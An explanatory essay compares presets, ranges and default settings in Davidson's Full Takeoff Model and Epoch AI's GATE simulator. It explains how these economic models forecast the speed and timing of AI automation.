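# Aggressive, central and conservative presets in AI takeoff and growth models

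## What a preset is and what the takeoff model calculates

Some researchers forecast AI progress with economic models that turn assumptions about spending, chips and algorithms into a dated path towards full automation. One of the most detailed is the Full Takeoff Model (FTM). Tom Davidson designed it at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, and Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, wrote the code. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) uses the model to estimate how long the world would need to get from AI that could do a fifth of all mental work to AI that could do all of it. Nobody knows the true values of many inputs to these models, so their builders often supply presets, which are ready-made sets of values with labels such as aggressive, best guess and conservative. Other writers have turned the resulting runs into separate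 stories about the future.

Epoch AI published the model on a website with an interactive "playground". When a visitor loads a preset, such as the best-guess one, the page fills in every input, including how much computation it takes to train an AI that can do any mental work, how fast research budgets grow, and how long a new chip design takes to reach the market. The simulation then produces a single set of projected curves, which is always the same for the same inputs. According to Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, the graphs cover the model's most important variables, and tables summarise the results. The visitor can change any input and run the model again. For example, lowering the amount of computation that training requires moves full automation to an earlier year.

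A preset is a named set of values for all of a model's inputs. The best-guess preset (called "central" in other models) contains Davidson's preferred values. The aggressive values make takeoff faster and the conservative values make it slower, and he chose both to span the range he thought plausible for each input. The code repository, Epoch AI's *Full Takeoff Model*, includes a command that runs all three presets side by side.

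A preset differs from a forecast, which is a claim about what will happen, usually with a probability attached. Davidson's forecast, for example, does not match his best-guess run. With every input at its best guess, takeoff lasts about five years. When he ran the model 10,000 times with randomly drawn inputs, a method known as Monte Carlo analysis, the median was about three years. The median was shorter partly because he discarded draws which implied that AI could already do more work than it visibly could, and the remaining draws lean towards faster takeoffs. He then adjusted the results by eye for things the model leaves out. His final forecast had a median of three years, with a 10% chance of less than about four months and a 10% chance of more than twenty years.

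The labels "aggressive" and "conservative" describe a preset's inputs. Each preset produces a single run, so the two outer presets do not mark the ends of a probability interval. The Monte Carlo analysis does provide such intervals. Among its runs that reach full automation by 2100, four in five have a takeoff of between 0.8 and 12.5 years. Epoch AI directed visitors to this analysis, rather than to any single run, as the best summary of which developments are plausible under the model.

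Planners in companies and governments use "scenario" to mean an account of how a particular future comes about, with people and institutions who act for reasons. They usually write several that differ in their logic. A preset contains only numbers, with no actors or events. The term is confusing because Davidson and Epoch AI both call a run with a given set of inputs a scenario, and Liu and Writer, in the script of an explanatory video about the model, apply the word to each random Monte Carlo run.

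### Effective compute and the feedback loop

Developers train an AI system by running a learning process on a large number of chips, and they count the work in FLOP, meaning single arithmetic operations. Better algorithms get the same result from fewer operations. Davidson folds both into one quantity, effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If the algorithms of 2025 are ten times as efficient as those of 2020, one FLOP in 2025 counts as ten. The model follows the effective compute in the largest training run anyone has done so far:

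effective compute = software efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

The three factors multiply, so their growth rates add. Software and chips improve with research spending, at rates Davidson fitted to historical data. Doubling the total ever spent on chip research yields about five doublings of FLOP per dollar, while doubling the total for software research yields about 1.25 doublings of efficiency.

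The model then links effective compute to what AI can do. Davidson measures AI's ability by the share of cognitive tasks it can perform, counting as cognitive any part of a job that a person could do remotely or that the brain does. For example, a plumber does cognitive work when inspecting a leak and deciding how to fix it. In the full-length *Takeoff speeds report*, he weights each task by what people earned from doing it in 2020. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can perform essentially all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional.

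The AGI training requirement is the effective compute needed to train AGI. Davidson's best guess is 1e36 FLOP using 2020 algorithms. That is more than eleven orders of magnitude (OOMs, or factors of ten) above the largest training run he knew of, which used about 3e24 FLOP. His best guess for AI that can do only 20% of tasks is 1e32 FLOP. The ratio between the two requirements, 10,000 or four OOMs, is the effective FLOP gap, and he thought anything from one to eight OOMs was possible. The model interpolates the requirements for levels of ability between 20% and 100%.

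Under every preset, the model assumes that some amount of computation would have been enough to train AGI with 2020 methods, and that later advances in algorithms only reduce the computation needed to get the same result.

The simulation moves forward in small time steps. At each step it calculates the effective compute of the largest training run and, from that, how many tasks AI can do. AI takes over those tasks, both in the general economy and in the research that improves chips and algorithms. In the next step, research progresses faster and a bigger economy has more to spend on training. All three factors in the product grow faster, so the next training run is larger and AI takes over more tasks. Davidson also assumes that AI research is somewhat easier to automate than the rest of the economy, which strengthens this feedback loop.

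The takeoff model calculates the effect of partial automation with a CES (constant elasticity of substitution) production function, a formula from growth economics that describes how far plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of another. Suppose AI automates half of all tasks. People move to the other half, each of those tasks gets twice the human labour, and output at least doubles. AI workers can also far outnumber the people they replaced, which raises output further until the tasks that only humans can do limit it. Automating a share *x* of tasks multiplies output by at least 1/(1 − *x*) and, with Davidson's best guess for the strength of this bottleneck, by at most 1/(1 − *x*)³. That means 2 to 8 times for half of all tasks, and 4 to 64 times for three quarters of them. The same calculation applies to research. In the full model, output is also limited by machines and buildings,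 which neither people nor AI can replace. Software research is similarly limited by the computation available for experiments.

Davidson first made a rough estimate of takeoff length without automation. Human investment alone raises effective compute by about 0.7 OOMs a year while developers can still claim a growing share of the world's AI chips for a single training run, and by about 0.4 once that share reaches its ceiling. At an average of 0.5, crossing a gap of four OOMs takes eight years. When the FTM treats human investment more carefully, with extra bottlenecks, this rises to about twelve years. Adding automation reduces it to about five. In the best-guess run, the feedback loop therefore shortens takeoff by about seven years, so the five-year estimate depends on the loop working as modeled.

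Investment also grows faster once AI could readily automate 6% of tasks, when the model assumes that investors "wake up" to AI's economic potential. The labour and capital going into chip research then grow by about 17% a year instead of 4%, and the labour going into software research by 25% instead of 20%. Davidson calls these assumptions "hacky". He chose the rates by judgement, after looking at examples such as American defence and space research after the Second World War, and did not derive them from what investors stand to gain.

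### Takeoff speed and timeline

Davidson defines takeoff speed as the number of years between the point when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and the point when it could readily automate all of them. A timeline is the calendar date of that second point. Liu and Writer illustrate the difference with a case in which researchers get stuck for 50 years and then build a superintelligence in a single day in 2075, which would be a very fast takeoff on a very long timeline.

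AI can "readily automate" a task when two conditions are met. First, organisations could profitably make the AI do the task after less than a year of engineering and reorganisation, if they gave it priority. Second, there are enough chips to run as many copies as it takes to replace everyone now doing the work. Neither condition requires that these workers have actually been replaced, so takeoff speed in the FTM measures capability rather than deployment. Davidson guesses in his companion post, *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, that if AI does what people want, deployment would take around ten years to spread from 20% of tasks to more than 95%, compared with roughly three years for capability.

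Davidson admits that the 20% starting point is fairly arbitrary. One isolated success, such as self-driving cars, could be enough to reach a 5% starting point, and by 50% AI might already have transformed the economy. At 20%, AI could add roughly $10 trillion a year to world output if firms used it wherever it was profitable.

Davidson wanted to show, among other things, that takeoff could be quick without any sudden leap in capability. In *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is too steep to ski down safely even though points a millimetre apart differ little in height.

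In the takeoff model, a change that speeds up takeoff can also delay full automation, so the label "aggressive" can mislead. If the AGI training requirement stays at 1e36 FLOP and the gap narrows from four OOMs to two, AI that can do 20% of tasks needs 1e34 FLOP instead of 1e32. Takeoff gets shorter because there is less distance to cover. But the AI that would have helped with research arrives later and has less time to help, so full automation comes later too. A narrow gap is therefore aggressive in the FTM's sense, which is a faster takeoff, but conservative about the date. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, one reviewer complained that this counterintuitive effect kept coming up and rightly advised Davidson to flag it in every comparison of more and less aggressive runs.

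### What the model took from Bio Anchors

The FTM grew out of Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecasting report, Bio Anchors, which used biological comparisons to estimate how much computation it would take to train human-level AI. These comparisons included the computation a human brain does while growing up and the computation evolution did to produce one. Bio Anchors combined a probability distribution over the training requirement with two trends. Algorithms improved at a steady exponential rate, which lowered the requirement, while better chips and bigger budgets steadily enlarged the training runs. In the forecast, AGI became possible once the largest run met the falling requirement.

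Davidson kept the requirement but replaced the steady trends by making progress in chips and algorithms depend on research spending, which rises as AGI comes nearer. He also let AI that falls short of AGI do useful work, and for this he needed the effective FLOP gap. This part of the model borrows from growth economics, and the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* on the project's website cites work on automation by Aghion, Jones and Jones.

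Both changes make the date earlier. Davidson compares the two models for three sizes of the training requirement, each paired with a corresponding gap. The column for 20% of tasks is the requirement divided by the gap.

| AGI training requirement (FLOP) | Effective FLOP gap | Requirement for 20% of tasks | Date in Bio Anchors | Date in the FTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1e33 | 3 OOMs | 1e30 | 2043 | 2038 |
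| 1e36 | 4 OOMs | 1e32 | 2050 | 2044 |
| 1e39 | 6 OOMs | 1e33 | 2062 | 2050 |

The Bio Anchors dates are for "transformative AI", a lower bar than full automation, so the real shift is larger than the table shows. Davidson's best-guess date moved about another five years earlier when he assumed developers could make up for a smaller training run by giving the finished AI more time on each task.

The table already resembles a set of presets, with three rows of inputs and a date for each. The rows differ only in how much computation the job takes. They share the same equations, the same premise that enough computation would do the job, and the same set of possible outputs. The FTM can calculate the year in which world output grows by 30% but, as Davidson points out, not the year in which AI becomes better than people at persuasion or deception, or the year in which it kills everybody if its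 makers have failed to align it with human aims.

People have still used runs like these to picture the future. *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, a later reworking of the model with newer data, sketches what the world might look like on the way to full automation. Its aggressive scenario reaches full automation in 2026, its central one in 2027 or 2028, and its conservative one in 2035. Do three presets cover what is uncertain about the arrival of such AI, or do they only change the speed of a single scenario?

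## The designers' case: three values that bracket each unknown

Davidson had little evidence for most of the takeoff model's inputs. In the full *Takeoff speeds report* he calls his figures for future AI investment "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data". He published his reasons for each input and gave it a range, because a single number would have hidden how weak the evidence was. Without any numbers, people would have been left comparing hunches about the final date.

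The best argument for this method is that it turns a vague disagreement about dates into a precise one about an input. The returns to software research are an example. OpenAI found that the computation needed for a fixed level of performance in image recognition halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2020. Spending on the research grew by roughly 20% a year over the same period. Without adjustment, these figures imply that efficiency doubles about 2.5 times for every doubling of cumulative research. Davidson halved this to 1.25, following Cotra, because researchers get quick feedback on image recognition and would find it harder to improve a system that nobody has yet built. Anyone who rejects the correction can enter 2.5 instead, and by Davidson's estimate AGI then arrives about three years sooner. Two people whose dates differ by three years may find that this input is their only disagreement,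 and can then argue about whether image recognition is a fair guide to AGI.

### From evidence to 1, 4 and 8 OOMs

Davidson considers the effective FLOP gap second only to the AGI training requirement in importance and uncertainty. To estimate the gap, he gave each of eight considerations in the *Takeoff speeds report* a weight from 1 to 5.

Two of them only limit how large the gap can be. The AGI training requirement is about 12 OOMs above the largest training run Davidson knew of, so the gap cannot be wider than that. He also judged that a run 300 times larger, at about 1e27 FLOP, would still not produce AI that could do a fifth of all cognitive work, which lowers the limit to nine OOMs.

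Davidson's experience with language models suggested a gap of about five orders of magnitude (OOMs) in effective compute. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, took about 2.5 OOMs more effective compute to train than GPT-2. After trying both, he guessed that AI able to do a fifth of language-based work would need two more improvements of that size to do all of it.

Davidson reached a similar figure by comparing different tasks. Lukas Finnveden had extrapolated the test scores of larger GPT models and projected that they would pass 90% on the easiest test four or five OOMs before they did so on the hardest. Davidson cut this to three, partly because newer training methods use computation more efficiently, then added two because real jobs vary far more than language tests do. Some kinds of training also take much more computation than others. AlphaStar, which DeepMind trained to play the video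 game StarCraft, is about the size of the first GPT model but took some 20,000 times as much computation to train. If part of the economy needs training like AlphaStar's, even a gap of eight OOMs is plausible.

Evidence from brains suggests a much smaller gap. Davidson concluded from several studies of brain volume and IQ that a 10% larger brain adds about 4.5 IQ points. Making a brain ten times larger takes about 24 successive increases of 10%, which would add roughly 110 points, enough to go from an IQ of 45 to 155. If AI models gain from size as brains do, and training compute grows with the square of a model's size, AI could cover this range with 100 times as much training compute, or two OOMs.

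Davidson admits that this means "extrapolating heroically". Nobody has studied people whose brains differ tenfold in size, and the calculation assumes that brain volume causes the whole correlation. It also treats ability as a single scale, although computers are far better at some tasks than others. A pocket calculator can multiply seven-digit numbers, which a person with an IQ of 45 cannot do mentally. AI will probably master its best tasks long before its worst, which makes the gap wider than the brain evidence implies.

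Task horizon could also widen it. The horizon, a concept from Bio Anchors, is roughly how long an AI has to work before its trainers can tell whether it did well. If training on ten-second tasks is enough to automate a fifth of the economy, but the rest requires month-long tasks, each training example for the rest takes more than 100,000 times as much compute. Davidson gave this argument little weight because he was unsure how useful the concept is.

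The remaining consideration is that partial automation is often awkward, which narrows the gap. An AI that can write a presentation from a suitably formatted plan saves little time if someone first has to write the plan in that format. Firms may therefore gain little from AI until it can do nearly all of a job, and by then full automation is close.

| Consideration | Implied gap | Weight (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
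| AGI training requirement | at most 12 OOMs | 5 |
| Limits of AI in 2022 | at most 9 OOMs | 3 |
| Differences between kinds of task | about 5 OOMs, 8 plausible | 4 |
| Improvement within one kind of task | about 5 OOMs | 3 |
| Task horizon | more than 5 OOMs | 2 |
| Brain size across animals | about 3 OOMs, 1 plausible | 2 |
| Brain size among humans | 2 to 3 OOMs, 0.5 plausible | 3 |
| Difficulty of partial automation | smaller than otherwise | 4 |

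Under these weights, the average across the five rows that contain a best guess is 4.2 OOMs, counting "more than 5" as 5. Davidson did a similar calculation with an adjusted version of the table, and it helped him settle on four.

The outer values, 1 and 8, require favoring some of the considerations over the others. The slides for a talk on the model, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, link a gap of one or two OOMs to the effect of brain size and the difficulty of automating just 20% of a job. They link a gap of four to eight to the variety of tasks in the economy and the uneven cost of training. Davidson finds both ends awkward because a gap below about two OOMs fits badly with how AI has improved with scale, and one much above five fits badly with the figures on human IQ.

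Some historical evidence supports the high end. AI took decades to cross the human range at chess, Go and draughts, whereas Davidson's model usually has it cross the human range at most jobs in under ten years. In the summary on Open Philanthropy's website, he cites this evidence against his own model as part of his best case for a slow takeoff. He also offers possible explanations for the difference. For example, only paid work counts towards takeoff, and the range of skill among people who play for money is much narrower than the range that includes amateurs.

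Davidson's best guess for the gap also depends on the AGI training requirement. It falls to two or three OOMs if AGI needs only 1e30 FLOP, and rises to five or six if AGI needs 1e38 or more. Someone who changes one of these inputs in the playground should probably change the other too.

### Growth rates and research returns

The *Takeoff speeds report* contains similar ranges for other inputs. The growth rates below apply after investors "wake up" to AI's potential.

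| Input | Conservative | Best guess | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in world spending on chips | 10% | 22% | 40% |
| Yearly growth in chip research | 8% | 17% | 35% |
| Yearly growth in software research | 15% | 25% | 40% |
| Time to raise the largest run's share of the world's chips tenfold | 4 years | 2 years | 6 months |
| Doublings of software efficiency per doubling of cumulative research | 0.8 | 1.25 | 5 |

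For the first row, Davidson used comparable cases to estimate how fast the world could expand chip production if it tried as hard as it could. He estimated 15% to 30% a year from the revenue of TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, 20% to 30% from munitions production in the Second World War, and 10% to 25% from the time it takes to build a chip factory. The midpoints of these ranges average about 22%. He thought growth below 10% was too slow for a world doing its best, and growth above 40% was too fast for such a complicated industry, because production would have to double in less than 21 months.

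The reasoning is crude, but readers can see where it might be wrong. Davidson himself points out that much of the wartime growth came from refitting existing factories, which would not work for advanced chips. For chip research, his upper value of 35% comes partly from American space research, which grew by 36% a year from a small base between 1954 and 1966. He doubted that chip research, a much larger field, could grow faster.

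The range for software returns is lopsided, with an aggressive value four times the best guess and a conservative value about a third below it. The uncorrected figure from image recognition, 2.5, lies well inside the range.

The range also includes 1, which is a threshold in the model. If AI does all software research on a fixed stock of chips, better software lets those chips run more AI researchers. With returns above 1, doubling the cumulative research more than doubles the number of these researchers, so each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the one before, while with returns below 1 each takes longer. The choice between 0.8 and 1.25 therefore determines whether software progress can accelerate without new chips. Davidson expects returns to fall as software approaches its limits, so even the fast case eventually slows.

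### Dividing distance by speed

The slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, calculate the length of takeoff in all three cases by dividing the size of the gap by the yearly growth of effective compute in the largest training run.

| Case | Effective FLOP gap | Growth per year | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 1 OOM | 2 OOMs | half a year |
| Median | 3.5 OOMs | 1.3 OOMs | about 3 years |
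| Conservative | 8 OOMs | 0.5 OOMs | 16 years |

The median speed starts from the preceding decade, when effective compute grew by about one order of magnitude a year. Higher spending contributed 0.5 of this, better algorithms 0.4 and cheaper computation 0.1. During takeoff, the contribution from spending falls to 0.3 as developers run into limits on budgets and the number of chips in the world. AI's help with research roughly doubles the contributions from algorithms and cheaper computation, to 0.8 and 0.2, which brings the total to 1.3.

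The longest takeoff in the table is 32 times the shortest. The gap accounts for a factor of eight and the speed for a factor of four, so the argument about brains and benchmarks affects the result more than the one about chip factories and research budgets.

The same division gave Davidson's rough estimate of eight years without automation. The best-guess run takes only five years, even though it includes delays that the rough estimate ignores. One delay comes from chip research, where progress depends on the total ever spent. If growth in yearly spending suddenly rises from 5% to 17%, growth in that total takes about eight years to reach even 10%. The simulation also allows for researchers who duplicate each other's work, and for the years it takes to build up a stock of new chips.

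AI's help then shortens the resulting twelve years by a factor of about 2.5. In a footnote to the summary on Open Philanthropy's website, Davidson derives almost exactly this factor from a much simpler model. Let *x* be the distance still to go, which falls from 1 to 0 as AI takes over all tasks. Without automation, progress has a constant speed of 1, so the last fraction *f* of the distance takes a time *f*. With automation, the speed is 1/*x*, so progress is twice as fast at the halfway point. The last fraction then takes

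∫₀ᶠ *x* d*x* = *f*²/2

and the ratio of the two times is 2/*f*. Takeoff begins when AI can do 20% of tasks, so *f* is 0.8 and the ratio is 2.5. Twelve years divided by 2.5 is about five.

The factor varies across presets. An appendix to the *Takeoff speeds report* lists runs with and without AI's help. The following three share Davidson's middle assumption about timelines.

| Settings | Takeoff without AI's help | Takeoff with AI's help | Ratio |
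|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 0.9 years | 0.4 years | 2.3 |
| Best guess | 14.0 years | 5.0 years | 2.8 |
| Conservative | 46.5 years | 27.0 years | 1.7 |

The appendix gives 14 years for the best-guess run without automation, while the summary gives about 12. More important, the feedback loop is weakest under the conservative settings. A conservative run is slower partly because it has further to go and partly because AI speeds up its own development less. The full model's results also range from about five months to 27 years, a wider spread than in the slides.

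### Percentiles or limits

Someone who wants to replace Davidson's outer values with their own needs to know how extreme to make them, and Davidson and Epoch AI give different answers. Epoch AI's documentation for the Monte Carlo code equates the aggressive, best-guess and conservative values with the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of a distribution. On this reading, the FLOP gap has a 5% chance of being smaller than one OOM and a 5% chance of being larger than eight.

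According to the summary on Open Philanthropy's website, no draw falls outside the conservative and aggressive values. For each input, half of the draws lie between the conservative value and the best guess, and half between the best guess and the aggressive value. Within each half the draws are log-uniform, so a draw is as likely to fall between 1 and 2 as between 2 and 4. The only exception is the AGI training requirement, for which Davidson used the distribution from Bio Anchors.

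Under this procedure, one draw in eight has a gap of between seven and eight OOMs, and none has a gap of nine. For software returns, a quarter of the draws fall below the threshold of 1 and a quarter above 2.5. These proportions apply before Davidson discards draws that conflict with what AI could visibly do at the time.

His wording fits percentiles better than limits. In the *Takeoff speeds report* he writes that he would not be surprised by a gap of one OOM or eight, and that he would be surprised if spending on chips grew by less than 10% or more than 40% a year. Neither statement rules out values beyond the range. Cutting off those values made extreme results rarer in the Monte Carlo analysis than his beliefs implied. He noticed this, but he also thought he had made the inputs too strongly correlated, which makes extreme results more common. He did not estimate the size of either error,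 so it is unclear whether they cancel out.

### The playground's four reports

The playground's website also has four reports, which Epoch AI produced by running the model many times. One of them, the timelines analysis, compares several runs, including aggressive and conservative ones for short, medium and long timelines.

Another ranks the inputs by importance. For each input in turn, the program runs the model with the conservative value and then with the aggressive one, while every other input stays at its best guess. The larger the difference in the length of takeoff, the higher the input ranks. From this analysis, Open Philanthropy's summary lists the seven inputs that matter most for takeoff speed, in order:

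1. the AGI training requirement
2. the effective FLOP gap
3. how much research loses in efficiency when more people work on it at once
4. the returns to software research
5. how much easier AI research is to automate than the rest of the economy
6. how far the tasks that AI cannot yet do hold back research
7. how far extra thinking time for the finished AI can make up for a smaller training run

In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, one of the report's reviewers named the FLOP gap as the most important input to estimate. The ranking helps decide which inputs to research, but an input can rank high either because the model is sensitive to it or because Davidson gave it a wide range. Software returns probably rank higher because of their wide range, with an aggressive value more than six times the conservative one.

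The method also misses the effects of changing inputs together, and Epoch AI itself calls the analysis "superficial". The share of the world's chips that developers can use for one training run is not among the top seven, but the test holds the gap at four OOMs, where raising this share covers only about a quarter of the distance. With a gap of one or two OOMs, raising it can cover most or all of the distance within a few years. Davidson names a small gap combined with plenty of room to raise the share as one of the two main causes of takeoffs shorter than a year in the Monte Carlo analysis.

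The other two reports are Monte Carlo analyses of 10,000 runs each. Davidson added the second, "aggressive" one because his median for the AGI training requirement, 1e36 FLOP, was high compared with some other people's. The aggressive analysis uses a distribution with a median of about 1e31 FLOP.

| Result | Standard analysis | Aggressive analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Full automation, 10th percentile | 2029.6 | 2027.0 |
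| Full automation, median | 2043.3 | 2033.7 |
| Full automation, 90th percentile | 2100 or later | 2054.9 |
| Takeoff, median | 2.9 years | 1.7 years |
| Takeoff, 90th percentile | 12.5 years | 6.1 years |

Unlike an aggressive preset, this case changes only the training requirement. The other inputs still vary over their full ranges, so many runs combine a low training requirement with slow investment or poor research returns. Even so, the median date is almost ten years earlier and the median takeoff is about 40% shorter. If AGI is easier to train, there is less room for a large FLOP gap. Takeoff also starts while the largest training runs still use a small share of the world's chips, so developers have more room to scale up quickly.

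The change also affects the likelihood of a well-known prediction by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. In 2018 he argued that takeoff would be slow, meaning that world output would double over four years before it first doubled within a single year. According to the *Takeoff speeds report*, with Davidson's other inputs unchanged, this happens in 74% of runs with the standard training requirement and 49% with the lower one.

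## Epoch's GATE simulator: one default, ranges and optional switches

In March 2025, two years after the takeoff playground, Epoch AI released a second simulator of AI automation, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model (GATE). GATE calculates how investment in AI, the automation of work and world output affect one another. It handles unknown inputs differently from the playground, giving each input one default value and a permitted range. Users who think the model leaves out something important can also turn on any of three "add-ons", which change the model's equations instead of its input values.

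GATE had presets, at least for a time. The technical paper, *GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2025), says that users can change inputs one by one or choose "pre-specified bundles of parameters", such as the median, 5th percentile or 95th percentile values. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who reviewed the paper and the website for Epoch AI, ran a "95th percentile scenario", so the version he tested had at least one such bundle. The paper does not call any bundle aggressive or conservative, and Epoch AI's documentation lists only the defaults.

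Users cannot tell from a percentile label whether a bundle of inputs is fast or slow. A high AGI training requirement delays automation, while high returns to research bring it forward, so a bundle with every input at its 95th percentile would mix slow settings with fast ones. Greenblatt evidently thought his bundle was fast, because he complained that its results were much less aggressive than his own median expectation. He could not tell which inputs explained the difference, and he asked for presets closer to the views of people like him. The percentiles came from published estimates, which may not cover all informed views.

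GATE's web interface, which Epoch AI calls the sandbox, was still online in February 2026. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), Anson Ho, who had worked on GATE, asked an AI coding tool to rebuild the interface and compared the result with "the existing live version", which had more than forty inputs and a mode for comparing runs. It is unclear whether the sandbox still runs. An early version of the documentation introduced it, but the current text at the same address describes only the model, and Epoch AI does not seem to have announced a closure.

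### A planner decides how much to invest

GATE has the same kind of feedback loop as Davidson's model, in which automation raises output and some of the increase pays for more AI. GATE's tasks include physical work, whereas Davidson counted only cognitive tasks.

The more important difference is in how the two models set investment. Davidson entered growth rates for research and chip spending by hand and raised them at the point where investors "wake up". GATE instead has an imaginary planner who knows the model's equations and can foresee the results of every decision. Each year, the planner divides world output between consumption, ordinary capital such as machines and buildings, AI hardware, hardware research and software research. The planner also divides the available computation between training AI and running it. The aim is to make lifetime consumption as valuable as possible, which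 means maximising

∫ e^(−(β − g)t) × (c(t)^(1−η) − 1)/(1 − η) d*t*

Here *c(t)* is the consumption of a typical household in year *t*, β is the discount rate on future consumption (5% a year by default), *g* is population growth, and η determines how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Building more chips lowers consumption now and raises it later, and the planner weighs the loss against the gain.

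No formula gives the best plan, so the program starts with a guess and improves it in small steps. A plan has five independent choices for each year and typically covers 160 years, so the program adjusts 800 numbers together. It then reports the first 80 years.

Epoch AI used a planner to avoid arbitrary assumptions about how AI companies compete. The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed GATE, points out that sufficiently complete markets would produce the same result as a planner, except where research benefits people who did not pay for it. Users cannot enter an aggressive value for investment growth because the model calculates investment. To lower it, a user has to change the assumptions that determine it, for example by making the planner less patient or chips harder to produce.

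GATE's default settings already make it expensive to add AI chips quickly. Adding half as many chips as already exist within a year costs 3.75 times their normal price, and adding as many as already exist costs ten times.

### Defaults and ranges

The paper by Erdil and colleagues contains a default and a range for most inputs, including these five:

| Input | Default | Range |
|---|---|---|
| AGI training requirement, in effective FLOP | 1e36.5 | 1e33 to 1e41 |
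| FLOP gap fraction | 0.55 | 0.4 to 0.8 |
| Substitution between tasks (ρ) | −0.65 | −5 to −0.2 |
| Maximum software efficiency, relative to 2025 | 1e4 | 50 to 1e8 |
| Time scale for expanding the stock of AI chips | 2 years | 1 to 4 years |

The training requirement comes from Bio Anchors, as Davidson's did. GATE expresses the gap as a fraction of the distance that AI developers still have to cover to reach that requirement. The largest training run at the start of 2025 used about 5e25 FLOP, almost 11 OOMs below the default requirement. With a fraction of 0.55, the share of tasks that AI can do stays at its initial 10% until the last six OOMs, when AI takes over the remaining tasks. Using more computation on each task can substitute for up to 2.5 OOMs of training, so AI can reach each level of ability somewhat earlier.

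GATE expresses the gap as a fraction, so the gap adjusts automatically when the training requirement changes. It shrinks to four OOMs if the requirement is 1e33 and grows to more than eight if it is 1e41. In the 2023 playground, users who changed the requirement should probably have changed the gap themselves.

The substitution input, ρ, measures how much the tasks that AI cannot yet do hold back the rest. If AI does a share *x* of all tasks and people move to the others, the economy's effective labour (human and AI work combined) can grow by a factor of at most

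1/(1 − *x*)^(1 − 1/ρ)

The default exponent is about 2.5, so automating half of all tasks multiplies effective labour by at most 5.8. Davidson's best guess was an exponent of 3 (ρ = −0.5), so GATE's default bottleneck is slightly stronger than his. Across the range for ρ, the maximum multiplier from automating half of all tasks varies from 2.3 to 64.

Davidson's outer values all spanned what he found plausible, but GATE's ranges are less uniform. The range for the training requirement follows the distribution in Bio Anchors, while the range for the chip time scale simply runs from half the default to double it. Some limits also help keep the software stable. Erdil and colleagues warn that extreme values of ρ, η or the gap fraction can make the program unstable or produce a "jumpy" path of automation. Epoch AI advised users who got a surprising result to change the inputs slightly and run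 the simulation again, since a large change in the result would suggest an error in the calculation. Greenblatt tried one setting for which the simulation never finished.

The paper is also inconsistent about six of its defaults:

| Input | Default in the paper's tables | Value in its text |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum software efficiency | 1e4 | 1e5 |
| Yearly spending on software research | $5 billion | $10 billion |
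| FLOP gap fraction | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Initial world output | $110 trillion | $105 trillion |
| Risk aversion (η) | 1.45 | 1.5 |
| Returns to scale in software research | 0.0625 | 0.14 |

The text sometimes contains both values. For example, it calculates software spending as $5 billion under a heading that gives $10 billion. The last default in the table, 0.0625 for software research, is below its range, which starts at 0.14. Hardware research has a default of 0.14 and a lower limit of 0.0625, so someone probably swapped the two numbers for software. Epoch AI's documentation lists the software default as 0.14 and otherwise agrees with the paper's tables.

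Most of these differences are small. The tenfold difference in maximum software efficiency matters more, because it determines whether the most that better algorithms can supply is four or five of the nearly 11 orders of magnitude between the largest run of 2025 and AGI.

### What the default produces

With its default settings, GATE immediately devotes about a fifth of world output to AI, or nearly $20 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI's launch post, *GATE* (2025). Potlogea and Ho, who co-authored the model, later reported in *AI and explosive growth redux* (2025) that the best plan for 2025 includes $25 trillion of AI investment, and that world output then grows by 23% in 2027. They call this "far too aggressive to be plausible".

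The planner invests so much because the reward is enormous and, by default, the planner knows that AI will eventually be able to do every task. Workers around the world earn about $50 trillion a year, and AI that could do all their work would capture much of that value. Reaching full automation even slightly sooner is therefore worth trillions of dollars, enough to justify buying chips at several times their normal price. GATE starts with an estimate of actual spending on AI hardware, $200 billion a year, but the planner can depart from it immediately.

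Economic growth accelerates long before AI can do all work. In the default run, growth can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks. Growth above 30%, which economists who study AI often call "explosive", requires AI to automate roughly 50% to 70% of tasks.

Erdil and colleagues chose middle estimates from the available evidence for most of GATE's default inputs, yet the result is far from what they expect to happen. Davidson's best-guess run also differed from his forecast, but only by about two years in takeoff length. A model's equations can therefore produce an extreme result even when every input has a central value. In GATE, much of this effect comes from assuming a planner who has perfect foresight and can redirect a quarter of the world economy in one year.

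### GATE A and GATE B

Epoch AI added the three switches to see whether more realistic obstacles would lower the results. Potlogea and Ho use "GATE A" for the default run and "GATE B" for a run with all three switches on.

The first switch, the "R&D wedge", represents research spillovers. Companies that pay for research keep only part of its benefits, since competitors and customers gain too, so they may invest less than would be best for everyone. GATE B sets the wedge to 10, which according to the technical paper means that the planner underestimates the returns to research by a factor of ten and never corrects the mistake. The switch represents only underinvestment, but Golub notes that companies may also invest too much in a race to become a monopoly, and that AI research can have harmful side effects they do not pay for.

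Another switch makes investors uncertain. The planner in GATE B sees a 50% chance that AI will never do more than 30% of tasks and a 50% chance that it will eventually do them all. Once AI passes 30%, the planner drops the pessimistic view. According to Epoch AI's documentation, the simulator always treats the highest possible limit as the true one, so AI still automates everything in GATE B, though the planner's doubts can delay investment. To simulate a world in which AI stalls, a user has to rule out full automation, for example by setting the limit at 80% of tasks. Epoch AI generally found similar results up to such a limit, as long as it was high enough.

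The last switch stops workers from changing tasks. In GATE A, people whose tasks AI has automated move to the remaining ones without delay or cost. When AI does 40% of tasks, each remaining task gets two thirds more human labour, and effective labour can rise by a factor of up to 3.7. If workers cannot switch tasks, as in GATE B, the limit is a factor of 2.2. Epoch AI considers both extremes unrealistic and includes them to show how much the assumption matters.

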